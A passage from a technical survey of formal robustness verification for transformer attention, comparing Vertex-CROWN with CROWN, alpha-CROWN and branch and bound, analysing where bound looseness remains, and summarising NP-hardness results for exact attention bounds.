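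Telling zeros from ones is easy, and both two-class models do it with over 99% accuracy. With ten digits, accuracy is 87.5%, and the verifier must prove that nine margins, instead of one, are positive for each image. At a radius of 0.03, Vertex-CROWN certified about twelve times as many images as CROWN, but still fewer than 20 of up to 1,500.

The table compares Vertex-CROWN only with plain CROWN, so it doesn't show how much of the gain requires an exact solution. CROWN's mean bound of −74.5 at a radius of 0.05 suggests that its relaxed attention weights fall far outside the range from 0 to 1, which true weights cannot do. Either of two simpler fixes missing from these tests might have recovered much of the loss. Requiring the weights to sum to one removed most of the slack in the earlier three-key example, and the better relaxations of Wei and colleagues more than doubled the certified rate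 on one MNIST network.

These images also have no attack results, so the uncertified ones could be fragile or merely hard to verify. This problem is common to transformer verifiers. Ataei points out that they do not guarantee how close their bounds are to the true worst case.

### Full transformer blocks

A transformer block normally follows attention with a residual connection and a small feedforward network (MLP). Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi tested the hybrid on one such block, trained on Fashion-MNIST and on greyscale CIFAR-10 images. The verifier must also relax the MLP in these models, which adds slack that the softmax solver cannot remove.

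These rates use a stricter denominator than the digit results. They are percentages of 500 cases, the first 100 evaluation images for each of five seeds, and misclassified images count as uncertified. A model's accuracy is therefore roughly the upper limit on its certified rate.

| Dataset and model | Accuracy | Radius | CROWN | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, width 32, 4 heads | 70.8% | 0.01 | 45.6% | 48.4% |
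| Fashion-MNIST, width 32, 4 heads | 70.8% | 0.02 | 5.6% | 14.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST, width 32, 4 heads | 70.8% | 0.03 | 0.0% | 5.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST, width 16, 2 heads | 67.2% | 0.02 | 9.6% | 25.2% |
| CIFAR-10 grey, width 32, 4 heads | 34.6% | 0.005 | 12.6% | 15.0% |
| CIFAR-10 grey, width 32, 4 heads | 34.6% | 0.01 | 0.4% | 2.6% |

On the larger Fashion-MNIST model at a radius of 0.02, the hybrid certified 70 of the 500 images and CROWN certified 28. The model classified 358 of the 500 correctly, so the hybrid's rate would be about 20% if only correctly classified images were counted, as they were for the digits. At the same radius, the hybrid certified almost twice as many images on the smaller model, although that model is slightly less accurate.

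The CIFAR-10 rise from 0.4% to 2.6% at a radius of 0.01 is an increase from only 2 cases to 13. The model is right only about a third of the time, and Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi describe it as a stress test. For a full-block MNIST model with 74.9% accuracy, the rise at a radius of 0.02 was from 10.2% to 14.3%. The MNIST figures count only correctly classified images, 200 for each of three seeds.

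How much each half of the hybrid contributes depends on the radius. On the larger Fashion-MNIST model at radius 0.01, the hybrid improved on CROWN's bound for only 31% of the correctly classified images, and the median improvement was zero. At 0.02, it improved the bound for 99.7% of them, with a median gain of 4.3. Vertex-CROWN alone certified 70 cases at that radius, the same number as the hybrid. The hybrid certifies every case that either method certifies, so Vertex-CROWN's 70 must include all 28 of CROWN's, and running CROWN as well added no certificates. This pattern agrees with the GPT-2 measurements in the section on slack.

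Large gains in the average bound did not always produce many certificates. At a radius of 0.03, the hybrid raised the mean bound on the Fashion-MNIST model from −38.2 to −4.6, but only 5.8% of cases reached the positive bound that a certificate requires.

### Tuned relaxations and branch and bound

Plain CROWN is a weaker baseline than α-CROWN or branch and bound. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi compared Vertex-CROWN with α-CROWN and branch and bound on small synthetic attention blocks, and with α-CROWN on a trained multi-head attention layer with a residual connection. They ran branch and bound in α,β-CROWN for up to 600 seconds per instance. A dash means they reported no result.

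| Test | Radius | CROWN | α-CROWN | Branch and bound | Vertex-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 keys, width 16 | 0.03 | – | 74.2% | – | 74.2% |
| 4 keys, width 16 | 0.05 | 12.5% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 62.5% |
| 4 keys, width 32 | 0.03 | 8.3% | 25.0% | 29.2% | 50.0% |
| 6 keys, width 16 | 0.03 | – | 58.3% | – | 59.1% |
| Residual block | 0.03 | 31.3% | 41.0% | – | 33.7% |
| Residual block | 0.05 | 0.0% | 6.7% | – | 16.3% |

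The two tests that include branch and bound have only 24 trials each. In the first, with 4 keys, a width of 16 and a radius of 0.05, Vertex-CROWN certified 15 trials and α-CROWN certified 12. Four trials were certified only by Vertex-CROWN and one only by α-CROWN. If the two methods were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur in more than a third of such experiments.

The lower bounds are stronger evidence, since Vertex-CROWN gave the higher bound on 21 of the 24 trials. In the second test, with a width of 32, it gave the higher bound on 23 of 24. It also certified six trials that α-CROWN missed, and missed none that α-CROWN certified. Vertex-CROWN was clearly tighter on these small blocks, but 24 trials per test are too few to estimate the difference in certified rates precisely.

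Results on the residual block were mixed. At a radius of 0.03, α-CROWN certified 41.0% of inputs with a mean bound of −0.5, and Vertex-CROWN certified 33.7% with a mean bound of −2.6. One likely reason is that Vertex-CROWN bounds the residual term separately from the attention term, while α-CROWN can tune its slopes to both at once. At 0.05, Vertex-CROWN certified 16.3% and α-CROWN 6.7%, so the exact softmax solution again helped most where the input region was large.

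A verifier could run both Vertex-CROWN and α-CROWN and keep the larger bound for each rival class, just as the hybrid does with plain CROWN. In the first 24-trial test, this would have certified at least 16 trials, more than either method alone. Vertex-CROWN took 0.03 to 0.07 seconds per trial, roughly a fortieth to a fiftieth of α-CROWN's time, so running it as well would take very little extra time on blocks of this size.

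Branch and bound did surprisingly poorly, certifying the same number of trials as α-CROWN in the first test and only one more in the second, although it ran for an average of 268 and 395 seconds per trial. Splitting can recover dependencies that a single score box discards if it has unlimited time, but within 600 seconds branch and bound returned "unknown" on 10 trials in the first test and 15 in the second. Two more trials in each test ended in errors. It found no counterexamples, so most of the uncertified trials remain unresolved.

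Results on trained models are much more favourable to branch and bound. Shi and colleagues, in their 2024 work on general nonlinearities, ran it on the three single-layer MNIST attention networks of Wei and colleagues at a radius of 0.02. The table gives the number of certified images out of 500, along with the number for which an attack found no counterexample:

| Network | Wei and colleagues | Tuned bounds, no splitting | With branch and bound | Survived the attack |
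|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 406 | 444 | 450 | 463 |
| Medium | 358 | 388 | 455 | 479 |
| Large | 206 | 176 | 232 | 482 |

On the medium network, splitting certified 67 more images and left 24 undecided. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi did not test Vertex-CROWN on these networks, so their 24-trial comparisons cannot show that it beats branch and bound on trained attention models in general.

Shi and colleagues also verified small vision transformers with one or two layers, trained on CIFAR-10. They kept only images that plain CROWN could not certify and an attack could not break, which left 67 to 92 per model. Tuned bounds without splitting certified at most 11 of these images. Branch and bound certified 49 to 72, and 47 to 70 when it split only the ReLUs. This suggests that the feedforward layers were a larger obstacle than attention in those models. If so, an exact softmax solution alone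 would probably have helped much less than it did on the digit classifiers.

### The cost of the surrounding bounds

On full blocks, Vertex-CROWN loses its speed advantage. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi timed the hybrid on their MNIST block model, averaging over three seeds with 200 images each:

| Component | Seconds per image |
|---|---|
| Plain CROWN | 0.106 |
| Bounds on scores, values and the suffix | 1.015 |
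| Exact softmax solver (estimated) | 0.0002 |
| Combining the two methods | 0.008 |
| Total for the hybrid | 1.129 |

The hybrid takes almost eleven times as long as CROWN and spends 90% of that time preparing the solver's inputs. The model has 4 heads and 16 tokens, so each head has 16 rows of 16 scores, which makes 1,024 scores across all heads. Each score needs its own proven interval, whereas plain CROWN's final pass bounds only the nine margins.

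The figure for the solver is an estimate scaled up from a separate timing test with 16 keys. One image requires 576 row problems, one for each combination of 9 rival classes, 4 heads and 16 rows. Solving them one by one would take about 0.2 seconds at the 0.00037 seconds per problem measured in that test, so the estimate assumes that the graphics processor handles many rows at once. Even without that assumption, building the other bounds would take most of the time.

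Some of this computation looks avoidable. Score intervals do not depend on the rival class, but the published algorithm constructs them inside the loop over rival classes. If the code does the same, computing the intervals once per image would save time. A verifier could also run CROWN first and use the exact solver only for rival classes that CROWN has not ruled out. For an image that CROWN certifies, this would skip the slow steps without changing the verdict.

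A slowdown of this size is not unusual for tighter attention bounds. Huang and colleagues tune the relaxations of the products inside attention. They needed up to 100 seconds to check one perturbation radius on a three-layer text model, compared with up to 21 seconds for the fixed relaxations. On the Yelp reviews, the better of their two methods increased that model's average certified Euclidean radius by about 9%, from 0.130 to 0.142.

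### Depth and rounding

Vertex-CROWN has no published results on models with more than one block. The test models also lack layer normalisation, which rescales each token's vector and is applied in every block of most transformers. Greater depth could increase or reduce the benefit of the exact solution. Score intervals widen as errors accumulate from layer to layer, and the exact solution has helped most when intervals were wide. But the bounds on the values and the suffix also loosen with depth, and that loosening can outweigh any gain at the softmax.

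All the certified rates above come from ordinary floating-point software, so strictly speaking they count successful runs of a program, not formal proofs. In *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026) tested five leading verifiers on networks, some with softmax attention, whose robustness they could prove by hand. The tests exposed several numerical-tolerance problems and a programming bug in widely used tools, so the distinction matters in practice. Because the correct answers are known in advance, the same method could also measure how many robust inputs Vertex-CROWN fails to certify, which cannot be determined from its published image results.

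## The looseness that remains after softmax is solved exactly

Vertex-Softmax finds the exact minimum over a score box, but most inputs remained uncertified on the full transformer blocks. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi trace the remaining slack to four sources in other steps of the verifier: scores that vary together, values that vary with the scores, rows whose worst cases need different inputs, and the relaxation of later layers. A fifth source comes earlier in the calculation, where the interval for a single score may be wider than the range the network can produce.

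### Score intervals that are too wide

Each score is a sum of products of query and key coordinates, and the interval-product rule treats the two factors in each product as independent. For example, a head with one coordinate might have query q = 1 + x and key k = 1 − x, where the input x lies in [−1, 1]. Both q and k range over [0, 2], so the rule gives a score interval of [0, 4]. The true score is 1 − x², which lies in [0, 1], because q is large only when k is small.

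With a second key whose score is fixed at 0 and c = (−1, 0), the extra width loosens the bound. The objective is −a_1, which is smallest when the first score is highest. Its exact minimum is −0.982 if the upper end of the first score's interval is 4, and −0.731 if it is 1. The softmax solver uses the intervals it is given, so it returns −0.982 even though the network can't go below −0.731.

### Scores that cannot reach their worst ends together

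A score box can be loose even when every interval in it is exact. In the earlier example with c = (1, 2, 4), if all three scores equal the same input, the objective is always 2.333, but the exact minimum over the box is 1.426.

This kind of dependence is common in attention. All the scores in a row share one query, so if the query changes, the scores of keys with similar vectors rise or fall together.

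### Score–value coupling

Perturbing a token changes both its score and the value it contributes, but Vertex-CROWN fixes each value's contribution at its worst-case bound before minimising over the scores.

Ataei constructs a two-key head in which this separation causes all of the slack. The query and the second key are fixed, and the first key moves along a line in a direction that raises its score and lowers its value. The following numbers fit that description. The first key moves by u, where |u| ≤ ρ, and has score λu and value 1 + ρ − u. The second key has score 0 and value 0. Ataei bounds the largest output instead of the smallest, which only reverses the signs. With λ = 0.5 and ρ = 0.2, the head behaves as follows:

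| u | Score | Weight | Value | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | −0.1 | 0.475 | 1.4 | 0.665 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 1.2 | 0.600 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.525 | 1.0 | 0.525 |

The largest output is 0.665, at u = −0.2, where the value is highest and the weight is lowest. A verifier that treats scores and values separately combines the highest weight with the highest value and gets 0.525 × 1.4 = 0.735. No input produces that combination. The gap is about 0.070, and for any λ and ρ up to 0.5 it equals

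(1 + 2ρ) · tanh(λρ/2).

Here the score interval, the value range and the softmax step are all exact, and a better calculation with the same intervals cannot remove the remaining looseness. To see why, it helps to compare a second head, where the key moves in two independent coordinates, each between −0.2 and 0.2. One coordinate sets the score and the other sets the value. The score interval is still [−0.1, 0.1] and the value range is still [1.0, 1.4], but the highest weight and the highest value can now occur together, so the output can reach 0.735. A verifier that uses only the intervals cannot distinguish the two heads, so it must return the same bound for both. That bound must be at least 0.735 to be sound on the second head, which leaves a gap of at least 0.070 on the first.

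This gap remains a substantial fraction of the distance between the head's largest and smallest outputs as the perturbation shrinks. The fraction is 50% at ρ = 0.2 and 41% at ρ = 0.1, and it approaches a third as ρ goes to zero. The separate bound would be exact if the first key's value rose with its score, because the highest weight and the highest value would then occur at the same u.

Splitting the input recovers part of the link. If the verifier handles u in [−0.2, 0] and [0, 0.2] separately, the larger of its two bounds is 0.700, which halves the gap to 0.035. Using four pieces halves it again. Splitting takes little computation along a single line, but the number of pieces grows quickly when many tokens move in many directions. A later section covers a semidefinite relaxation that restores the link without splitting.

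### Rows that need different inputs

A verifier adds the minima of all rows and heads, although the same input determines the scores in all of them. In an example with two rows of two keys each, the scores are (x, 0) in the first row and (−x, 0) in the second, with x in [−1, 1]. The margin is the sum of the two rows' first weights, minus 0.8. Those weights sum to 1 for every x, so the margin is 0.2 and the prediction is robust.

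The network can reach each weight's minimum of 0.269, but the first requires x = −1 and the second x = 1. Adding the two minima gives a lower bound of 0.538 − 0.8 = −0.262, so the certificate fails even though both row problems have been solved exactly.

A looser softmax bound succeeds here. The tangent to the LSE lower bound at the centre is 0.443 + 0.222x for the first row and 0.443 − 0.222x for the second. Adding them cancels x and leaves 0.887, so the margin is at least 0.087. CROWN's backward pass preserves this kind of cancellation between rows.

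### Relaxation of the suffix

The objective coefficients come from a linear lower bound on the suffix, and that bound may already be too loose. Suppose two neurons after the attention layer receive the same attention output o, which ranges over [−1, 1]. One adds ReLU(o) to the margin, the other subtracts it, and a constant term adds 0.2, so the margin is always 0.2.

CROWN replaces the ReLU that is added by its lower line, αo, and the one that is subtracted by its upper line, (o + 1)/2. The result is

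m ≥ (α − 0.5)o − 0.3.

The best slope is α = 0.5, which gives −0.3. At this slope the attention output does not appear in the bound, so every coefficient in the row problem is zero and a tighter minimum for that row would not change the bound.

Tighter attention bounds can still help by narrowing the range of o before the verifier relaxes the suffix. If the true range of o were [−0.5, 0.5] and the verifier could prove it, the upper line would be lower and the margin bound would rise to −0.05. Few networks contain two neurons that cancel exactly, but neurons with overlapping inputs cause a milder form of the same looseness.

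### The measured breakdown

Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi measured these losses on very small random problems with a perturbation radius of 0.20. With two-dimensional inputs, they could evaluate the network on a dense grid and compare its lowest value with the certified bound. The table gives gaps averaged over random seeds, and a dash marks a source of loss they did not report for that test.

| Test | Already removed at the softmax | Score box | Values | Separate rows | Suffix | Remaining gap |
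|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attention row | 0.048 | 0.048 | 0.157 | – | – | 0.205 |
| Two rows with a residual connection | 0.168 | 0.228 | – | 0.151 | – | 0.379 |
| ReLU suffix | – | – | – | – | 0.625 | 0.625 |

The first column of numbers measures how much the exact solver improved on the LSE bounds of Wei and colleagues over the same score boxes, so it is not part of the remaining gap. The other sources add up to the last column (0.048 + 0.157 = 0.205 in the one-row test). With LSE bounds, that gap would have been 0.253, so solving softmax exactly removed 19% of it. In the two-row test, it removed 31%.

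From these figures, Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi conclude that the value bounds and the suffix are now the main sources of looseness. That fits the first test, where the value bounds account for 77% of the remaining looseness, but in the two-row test the score box is the largest source, at 60%. In the ReLU test, the whole gap is attributed to the suffix, so the test cannot show how suffix slack compares with other sources in the same network.

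The measurements are diagnostics rather than proofs, because a grid can miss the worst input and make a gap look slightly larger than it is. The radius is ten times the 0.02 used in many of the image tests, and the shares may well differ at smaller radii or in trained networks.

### Planes for query–key products

Better bounds on the products of queries and keys reduce the score-box part of the gap. For a product xy with x in [x⁻, x⁺] and y in [y⁻, y⁺], four planes are available:

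| | First plane | Second plane |
|---|---|---|
| Below xy | y⁻x + x⁻y − x⁻y⁻ | y⁺x + x⁺y − x⁺y⁺ |
| Above xy | y⁺x + x⁻y − x⁻y⁺ | y⁻x + x⁺y − x⁺y⁻ |

Like the lower plane derived earlier, each one follows from multiplying two factors that cannot be negative.

The 2020 verifier by Shi and colleagues always uses the first plane of each pair, and they proved that no other plane has a smaller average gap over the rectangle. The verifier then replaces the query and key coordinates with their own linear bounds in the input and sums over the coordinates to get linear bounds on the whole score. To save time, it carries these bounds forward through each attention layer as functions of the perturbed words only. On reduced Yelp models, this gave almost the same average Euclidean radius as a fully backward pass, 0.946 compared with 0.947, in 26 seconds instead of 140.

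Their main tests used sentiment classifiers with one to three layers and four attention heads. On the SST film reviews, the average certified Euclidean radius around one word was 0.454 with one layer and 0.173 with three. When two words could move at once, the averages were 0.229 and 0.083. These figures depend on the whole verifier, including its linear bounds on softmax and the feedforward layers, so they do not isolate the effect of the planes.

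Always using the same plane can lose much of the benefit. In the earlier example with q = 1 + x and k = 1 − x, the two upper planes are 2q and 2k. Each reaches 4 somewhere in the input range, so neither improves on the interval-product rule. Their average is q + k, which always equals 2 because x cancels. Using the average cuts the score interval from [0, 4] to [0, 2] and raises the exact softmax minimum from −0.982 to −0.881, compared with a true minimum of −0.731.

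### Tuning the planes

Huang and colleagues developed two families of adjustable planes. The first family starts from a curved bound. Write x̄ and ȳ for the midpoints of the two intervals and w_x and w_y for their half-widths. The function

L(x, y) = xy + (w_y/2w_x)(x − x̄)² + (w_x/2w_y)(y − ȳ)² − w_x w_y

lies below xy and is convex, so every tangent plane to it is also a sound lower bound. Its average gap is two thirds of w_x w_y, the smallest that any convex quadratic can achieve, while the best planes have an average gap of w_x w_y. The verifier can move the point of tangency to suit the property. The second family is the adjustable mixture of the two standard planes described earlier.

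The second family is the better one in principle. On the square where x and y both lie in [−1, 1], the curved bound is (x + y)²/2 − 1. Its tangent plane with slope t is

t(x + y) − 1 − t²/2,

while the mixture with the same slope, available for t between −1 and 1, is t(x + y) − 1. The mixture is higher everywhere unless t is zero. Steeper tangents exist, but inside the square none of them rises above the mixture with slope 1 or −1. The same holds on any rectangle, because the higher of the two standard planes at each point is the tightest convex lower bound on xy. Whatever sound lower plane a verifier chooses, some mixture is at least as high throughout the rectangle.

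The experiments agree. Huang and colleagues trained models with one to three attention layers and four heads on Yelp and SST, then perturbed one word at a time in 20 correctly classified examples from each dataset. That gave 60 Yelp cases and 50 SST cases. The table shows the average certified radius when the sum of absolute changes to the word's vector is limited:

| Model | Fixed planes | Tangent planes | Mixed planes | Gain from mixing |
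|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, 1 layer | 1.156 | 1.229 | 1.275 | 10.3% |
| Yelp, 2 layers | 1.081 | 1.078 | 1.141 | 5.6% |
| Yelp, 3 layers | 0.653 | 0.684 | 0.715 | 9.5% |
| SST, 1 layer | 2.859 | 2.621 | 2.868 | 0.3% |
| SST, 2 layers | 2.056 | 2.094 | 2.124 | 3.3% |
| SST, 3 layers | 1.505 | 1.525 | 1.554 | 3.2% |

Mixed planes had the highest average in every row. Tangent planes did worse than the fixed ones on two of the six models, most clearly on one-layer SST. The mixed family includes the fixed planes, so it should never do worse than them on any input, but the tuning problem is not convex and the search sometimes stops at a poor setting.

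In their results section, Huang and colleagues report that their method did better than the fixed planes in over 85% of cases. Their introduction, quoted earlier, claims that it verified 85% of previously unverifiable instances. The statement in the results section is more reliable, because the experiments compare certified radii and do not count newly verified instances.

Liu and colleagues reached the same mixtures by a different route, without citing that work. They begin with the higher of the two lower planes, P₁ and P₂, which is a tighter bound than either plane alone but is no longer linear. They write it with a ReLU:

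max(P₁, P₂) = P₁ + ReLU(P₂ − P₁).

Replacing the ReLU by its usual lower line, with a slope α between 0 and 1, gives (1 − α)P₁ + αP₂. The fixed plane of 2020 is the case α = 0. With this form, a transformer verifier can use existing methods for choosing ReLU slopes, and Liu and colleagues adapted two of them in a tool called BuFFeT.

One version computes the range of P₂ − P₁ and chooses the second plane if the range extends further above zero than below it, and the first plane if the opposite is true. As printed, this rule never favours either plane, because over the rectangle that defines the planes, the range always extends equally far on both sides of zero, by the product of the two interval widths. For example, if q lies in [1, 3] and k in [−1, 4], the difference runs from −10 to 10. The software evidently does choose between the planes, since its results differ from the baseline, but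 how it does so is not clear from the published formula.

The other version tunes every α by gradient steps on the final margin and stops as soon as the margin bound becomes positive. Their tests covered eight standard transformers with one, two, three or six layers, trained on SST or Yelp, and two versions of TinyBERT, a compact four-layer language model. With six layers, the largest improvement in certified radius was 1.8-fold for the rule and 3.6-fold for tuning. On TinyBERT, the largest improvement was about 2.7-fold. These are best cases on deeper models, so they don't contradict the smaller average gains that Huang and colleagues found.

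Across the ten models, tuning took 34 to 97 times as long as the fixed planes. On the six-layer SST model, finding the largest certified radius took an average of 11 seconds with the fixed planes, 13 with the rule and 974 with tuning.

Liu and colleagues also combined their tuned planes with the LSE softmax bounds on a three-layer SST model at one fixed radius. LSE improved the margin bound by an average of 1.18% over the baseline, tuned planes by 0.46%, and both together by 1.61%. The combined gain is almost the sum of the separate gains, which suggests that the two methods remove different slack. Tuned planes would probably complement an exact softmax solver in the same way, because the solver works with any sound score intervals, and narrowing them can raise its minimum but never lower it. Neither of the two 2026 papers on planes tested that combination.

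### The cost of bounding each product separately

Even the best choice of planes leaves slack when a score is a sum of many products. Suppose a query and a key each have 64 coordinates, as in GPT-2 small, and each vector can be anywhere within distance 1 of zero. Their inner product is then at most 1. But each coordinate ranges over [−1, 1], and any plane above xy on that square must be at least 1 at both (1, 1) and (−1, −1). Its value at the centre is the average of those two, so it is also at least 1 there, although the true product is 0. Adding 64 such planes gives an upper bound of at least 64, whatever slopes the verifier chooses.

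Ataei proves a general form of this result. When a verifier relaxes operations one at a time, its bound must allow for the worst curvature of each operation separately, even if no input produces all the worst cases at once. This loosens the bound less when the vectors lie far from zero and move only slightly, as in Ataei's GPT-2 tests, because the score is then nearly linear in the movement.

One remedy is to bound all the products in a score together. Ataei does this with a small semidefinite program for each score, which gives exactly 1 in the 64-coordinate example. On GPT-2, the resulting intervals were a median of 3.3 times narrower than those from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a standard bound on inner products. They are not always exact, and on synthetic problems with vectors centred away from zero, the bound was up to 1.40 times the true maximum. Each interval takes a fraction of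 a second to compute, so a model with 1,024 scores per image could need minutes for a step that now takes about one second.

The same loss occurs throughout a transformer block. Ataei perturbed one token at the input of a GPT-2 block, subtracted the block's linear approximation and bounded how much the remainder could change what a head in the next block reads. Over 132 cases, the theory predicted that bounding operations separately would overstate this remainder by a median factor of 140. At the two smaller radii tested, CROWN's actual bounds were 1.26 to 2.34 times the total predicted for separate operations. With softmax counted as a single operation, 79% to 92% of that total came from the feedforward layer's activation function and the products of attention weights and values, and solving softmax exactly reduces neither contribution.

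## Exact answers beyond the score box

Most of the looseness measured so far comes from letting quantities that vary together take their worst values separately. Optimising over the inputs themselves avoids this looseness but may take far too long. Ataei worked out when this optimisation is fast for a single attention head, which depends mainly on whether the query can vary.

### One head with a fixed query

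Suppose that the query token is fixed and that every other token moves within its own set, independently of the rest. The score s_j then depends only on token j. So does h_j, the amount that the value of token j contributes to the quantity the verifier wants to bound. (The row problem replaced h_j with a fixed coefficient c_j.) The head's output is

Σ_j exp(s_j) h_j / Σ_j exp(s_j).

As before, Ataei looks for the largest output.

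To find it, pick a trial number λ and ask whether the output can exceed λ. The denominator is positive, so multiplying through by it shows that the output exceeds λ exactly when

Σ_j exp(s_j)(h_j − λ) > 0.

Each term of this sum involves only one token. The largest possible sum is therefore found by maximising each term separately:

H(λ) = Σ_j μ_j(λ), where μ_j(λ) is the largest value of exp(s_j)(h_j − λ) over the allowed positions of token j.

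Some allowed input pushes the output above λ if and only if H(λ) is positive. Every term falls as λ rises, so H crosses zero exactly once, at the largest output any allowed input can produce. The tokens that maximise the terms at that λ form an input that attains this maximum, so the calculation gives both an exact certificate and the strongest possible attack.

Take three keys as an example:

- The query's own token is fixed, with a score of 0 and a contribution of 0.
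- Key 1 moves by u, between −1 and 1. Its score is u and its contribution is 2 − u, so it contributes less as it attracts more attention.
- Key 2 always contributes 0.5, and its score can be anything between −1 and 1.

For key 1, the term is exp(u)(2 − u − λ). For any λ between 0 and 2, its derivative is zero at u = 1 − λ, where the term equals exp(1 − λ). For key 2, the optimal score is its upper bound when λ is below 0.5 and its lower bound when λ is above 0.5.

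| λ | Best u | Fixed key | Key 1 | Key 2 | H(λ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 2.718 | 1.359 | 4.077 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1.649 | 0 | 1.149 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | −0.9 | 1.105 | −0.147 | 0.058 |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | 1.000 | −0.184 | −0.184 |

The crossing is at λ ≈ 0.924, with u ≈ 0.076 and the score of key 2 at −1. A verifier that uses only the score intervals and the range of each contribution must allow key 1 to have a score of 1 and a contribution of 3 at the same time. The best bound it can prove is 2.04, more than twice the true maximum.

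A solver can find the crossing by bisection or by Dinkelbach's method, which takes the output at any input as its first λ. With u and the score of key 2 both at 0, the output is 0.833. The best tokens for λ = 0.833 give an output of 0.922, and the best tokens for λ = 0.922 give 0.924. These are outputs of real inputs, so they approach the maximum from below. A certificate requires a λ at which H is not positive. For example, H(0.93) ≈ −0.016, which proves that the output never exceeds 0.93.

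Maximising one term is easy even when tokens have hundreds of coordinates, because only the pair (s_j, h_j) matters. As the token moves, this pair covers a region in the plane. If the token moves in a box with r coordinates, the region is a polygon with at most 2r corners, and the maximum is at a corner or at a point on an edge given by a simple formula. If the token moves in a ball or an ellipsoid, the region is a filled ellipse, and the maximum is at one of at most five boundary points, which the solver gets from a polynomial of degree four. For ellipsoids, evaluating H once takes time proportional to the number of keys. Bisection needs only a few more evaluations for each extra digit of accuracy.

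Ataei solved 17,280 such problems on GPT-2 small, covering every head at four query positions, five prompts and six radii. The fixed-query comparisons with CROWN in the section on slack use these exact worst cases. They also provide a test for attacks. A local search from several starting points reached the exact worst case, up to a negligible error, on all 2,880 problems at one of the query positions. The search is therefore a credible reference for similar heads with a moving query, although it is not guaranteed to find the worst case there.

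The assumptions fit the first layer of a network best. For example, a fixed token at the end of a prompt might attend to words that an attacker can change. In later layers, the vector at the query position already contains information from the other tokens, so it changes when they do, and the keys no longer vary independently. In the GPT-2 tests, a changing query widened the largest interval for the logarithm of an attention weight by a median factor of about 2.4.

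### Listed word substitutions

An attacker who replaces words with synonyms picks each replacement from a list, so a 20-word sentence with 10 candidates per word has 10²⁰ possible versions. The worst case for one attention head is still easy to compute, even when the query word can also change.

The solver tries the query word's 10 candidates one at a time. Once the query is fixed, each of the 19 other words has a list of 10 possible pairs (s_j, h_j). For each trial λ, the solver picks the best of the 10 terms for each of these words and adds up the results. This requires 190 terms for each query candidate, or 1,900 for all 10, instead of a separate calculation for every possible sentence.

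The words share a fixed total of attention, but they interact only through the single number λ. Once λ is fixed, the best synonym for each word no longer depends on which synonyms the attacker picks for the others. For example, suppose that one synonym has a score of 0 and contributes 1, and another has a score of 1 and contributes 0.6. Their terms are 1 − λ and 2.718(0.6 − λ), which are equal at λ ≈ 0.367. The second synonym raises the output more when λ is below this value, because it receives more attention, while the first is better above it because it contributes more.

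This result also covers only one head. In a second layer, every token's vector depends on all the substitutions, so the sum no longer splits into terms that each depend on one word. DeepT's synonym certificates apply to a whole network, but they are not exact because they rely on relaxations.

### Why a moving query makes the problem hard

When the query moves, each term of the test depends on two tokens, and all the terms share the same query, so they can't be maximised separately. Ataei proves that this problem is NP-hard when tokens move in boxes, even with only two tokens, one of which is the query.

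An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. A polynomial-time algorithm for an NP-hard problem would prove that P = NP, which most experts believe to be false. It would also yield polynomial-time algorithms for thousands of other problems that have resisted decades of effort.

The proof builds an attention head whose worst case reveals the answer to a known hard problem. Let the query token contain a vector u and the other token a vector u′, with every coordinate between −1 and 1. The query's own score and contribution are both 0. The other token always contributes 1, and its score is

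s = uᵀQu′ / T,

where Q is a matrix of integers and T is the sum of their absolute values. The output is then 1/(1 + exp(−s)). This rises with s, so maximising the output means maximising uᵀQu′. That expression is linear in each coordinate when the others are held still, so its maximum occurs with every coordinate at −1 or 1. The task has become a set of two-way choices that interact through Q.

With a suitable Q, those choices become the maximum cut problem, which is to divide a set of points, some of them joined by lines, into two groups so that as many lines as possible run between the groups. Let u′_i be 1 if point i is in one group and −1 if it is in the other. For each line joining points i and j, Q has one row that computes u′_i − u′_j and another that computes u′_j − u′_i. Each result is multiplied by its own coordinate of u, which can match the result's sign and so add its absolute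 value to the total. A line within a group then adds 0 and a line between the groups adds 4, so the largest value of uᵀQu′ is four times the size of the maximum cut.

A triangle has three points and three lines. If the points are split into two groups, two of them must share a group, so at most two lines can be cut, meaning that they run between the groups. Here T = 12 and the largest score is 8/12, which gives an output of 0.661. If all three lines could be cut, the score would be 1 and the output 0.731. A verifier that can decide whether the output reaches 0.7 can therefore decide whether all three lines can be cut. Deciding this is trivial for a triangle, but no known polynomial-time method finds the maximum cut of every large graph.

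This proof hardly depends on the softmax because, with two keys and fixed values, the softmax only converts the score into an output that increases with it. The same construction shows that even the exact upper end of a single score interval is NP-hard to compute over boxes, so a verifier usually has to approximate the intervals it gives to an exact softmax solver. Ataei adds that if the Unique Games Conjecture is true, no polynomial-time method can estimate the largest score within any factor below Grothendieck's constant, which is between 1.676 and 1.783. Complexity theorists often use this unproved conjecture to show that problems are hard to approximate.

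### A limit on approximation

Some NP-hard problems can be approximated to any desired accuracy in polynomial time. Ataei's second theorem shows that, if P ≠ NP, this is impossible for attention heads whose scores can vary by a moderate amount. The theorem covers heads with two tokens in boxes, one of them the query, and a score interval of length between 1.12 and 2. The ratio of the two attention weights can change by a factor of about 3 over an interval of length 1.12, and by a factor of 7.4 over one of length 2. Under the same assumption, no polynomial-time algorithm can return, for every such head, an upper bound that exceeds the true maximum by at most 1/200 of the output's range.

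The proof uses the same head but divides the score by a different number. In place of T, it uses an estimate of the largest value of uᵀQu′ that is never too low and at most 1.785 times too high. A semidefinite program, a type of convex optimisation over matrices, computes this estimate in polynomial time. The rest is a chain of error bounds:

1. The output's range is less than 0.463, so an error of 1/200 of that range is less than 0.003.
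2. Converting the output back into a score gives an error of less than 0.021.
3. Multiplying by the estimate gives the largest value of uᵀQu′ to within 3.8%, and therefore the maximum cut to within 3.8%.

In 2001 Johan Håstad had proved that estimating the maximum cut this accurately is NP-hard. The threshold is an error of 1/16, or 6.25%.

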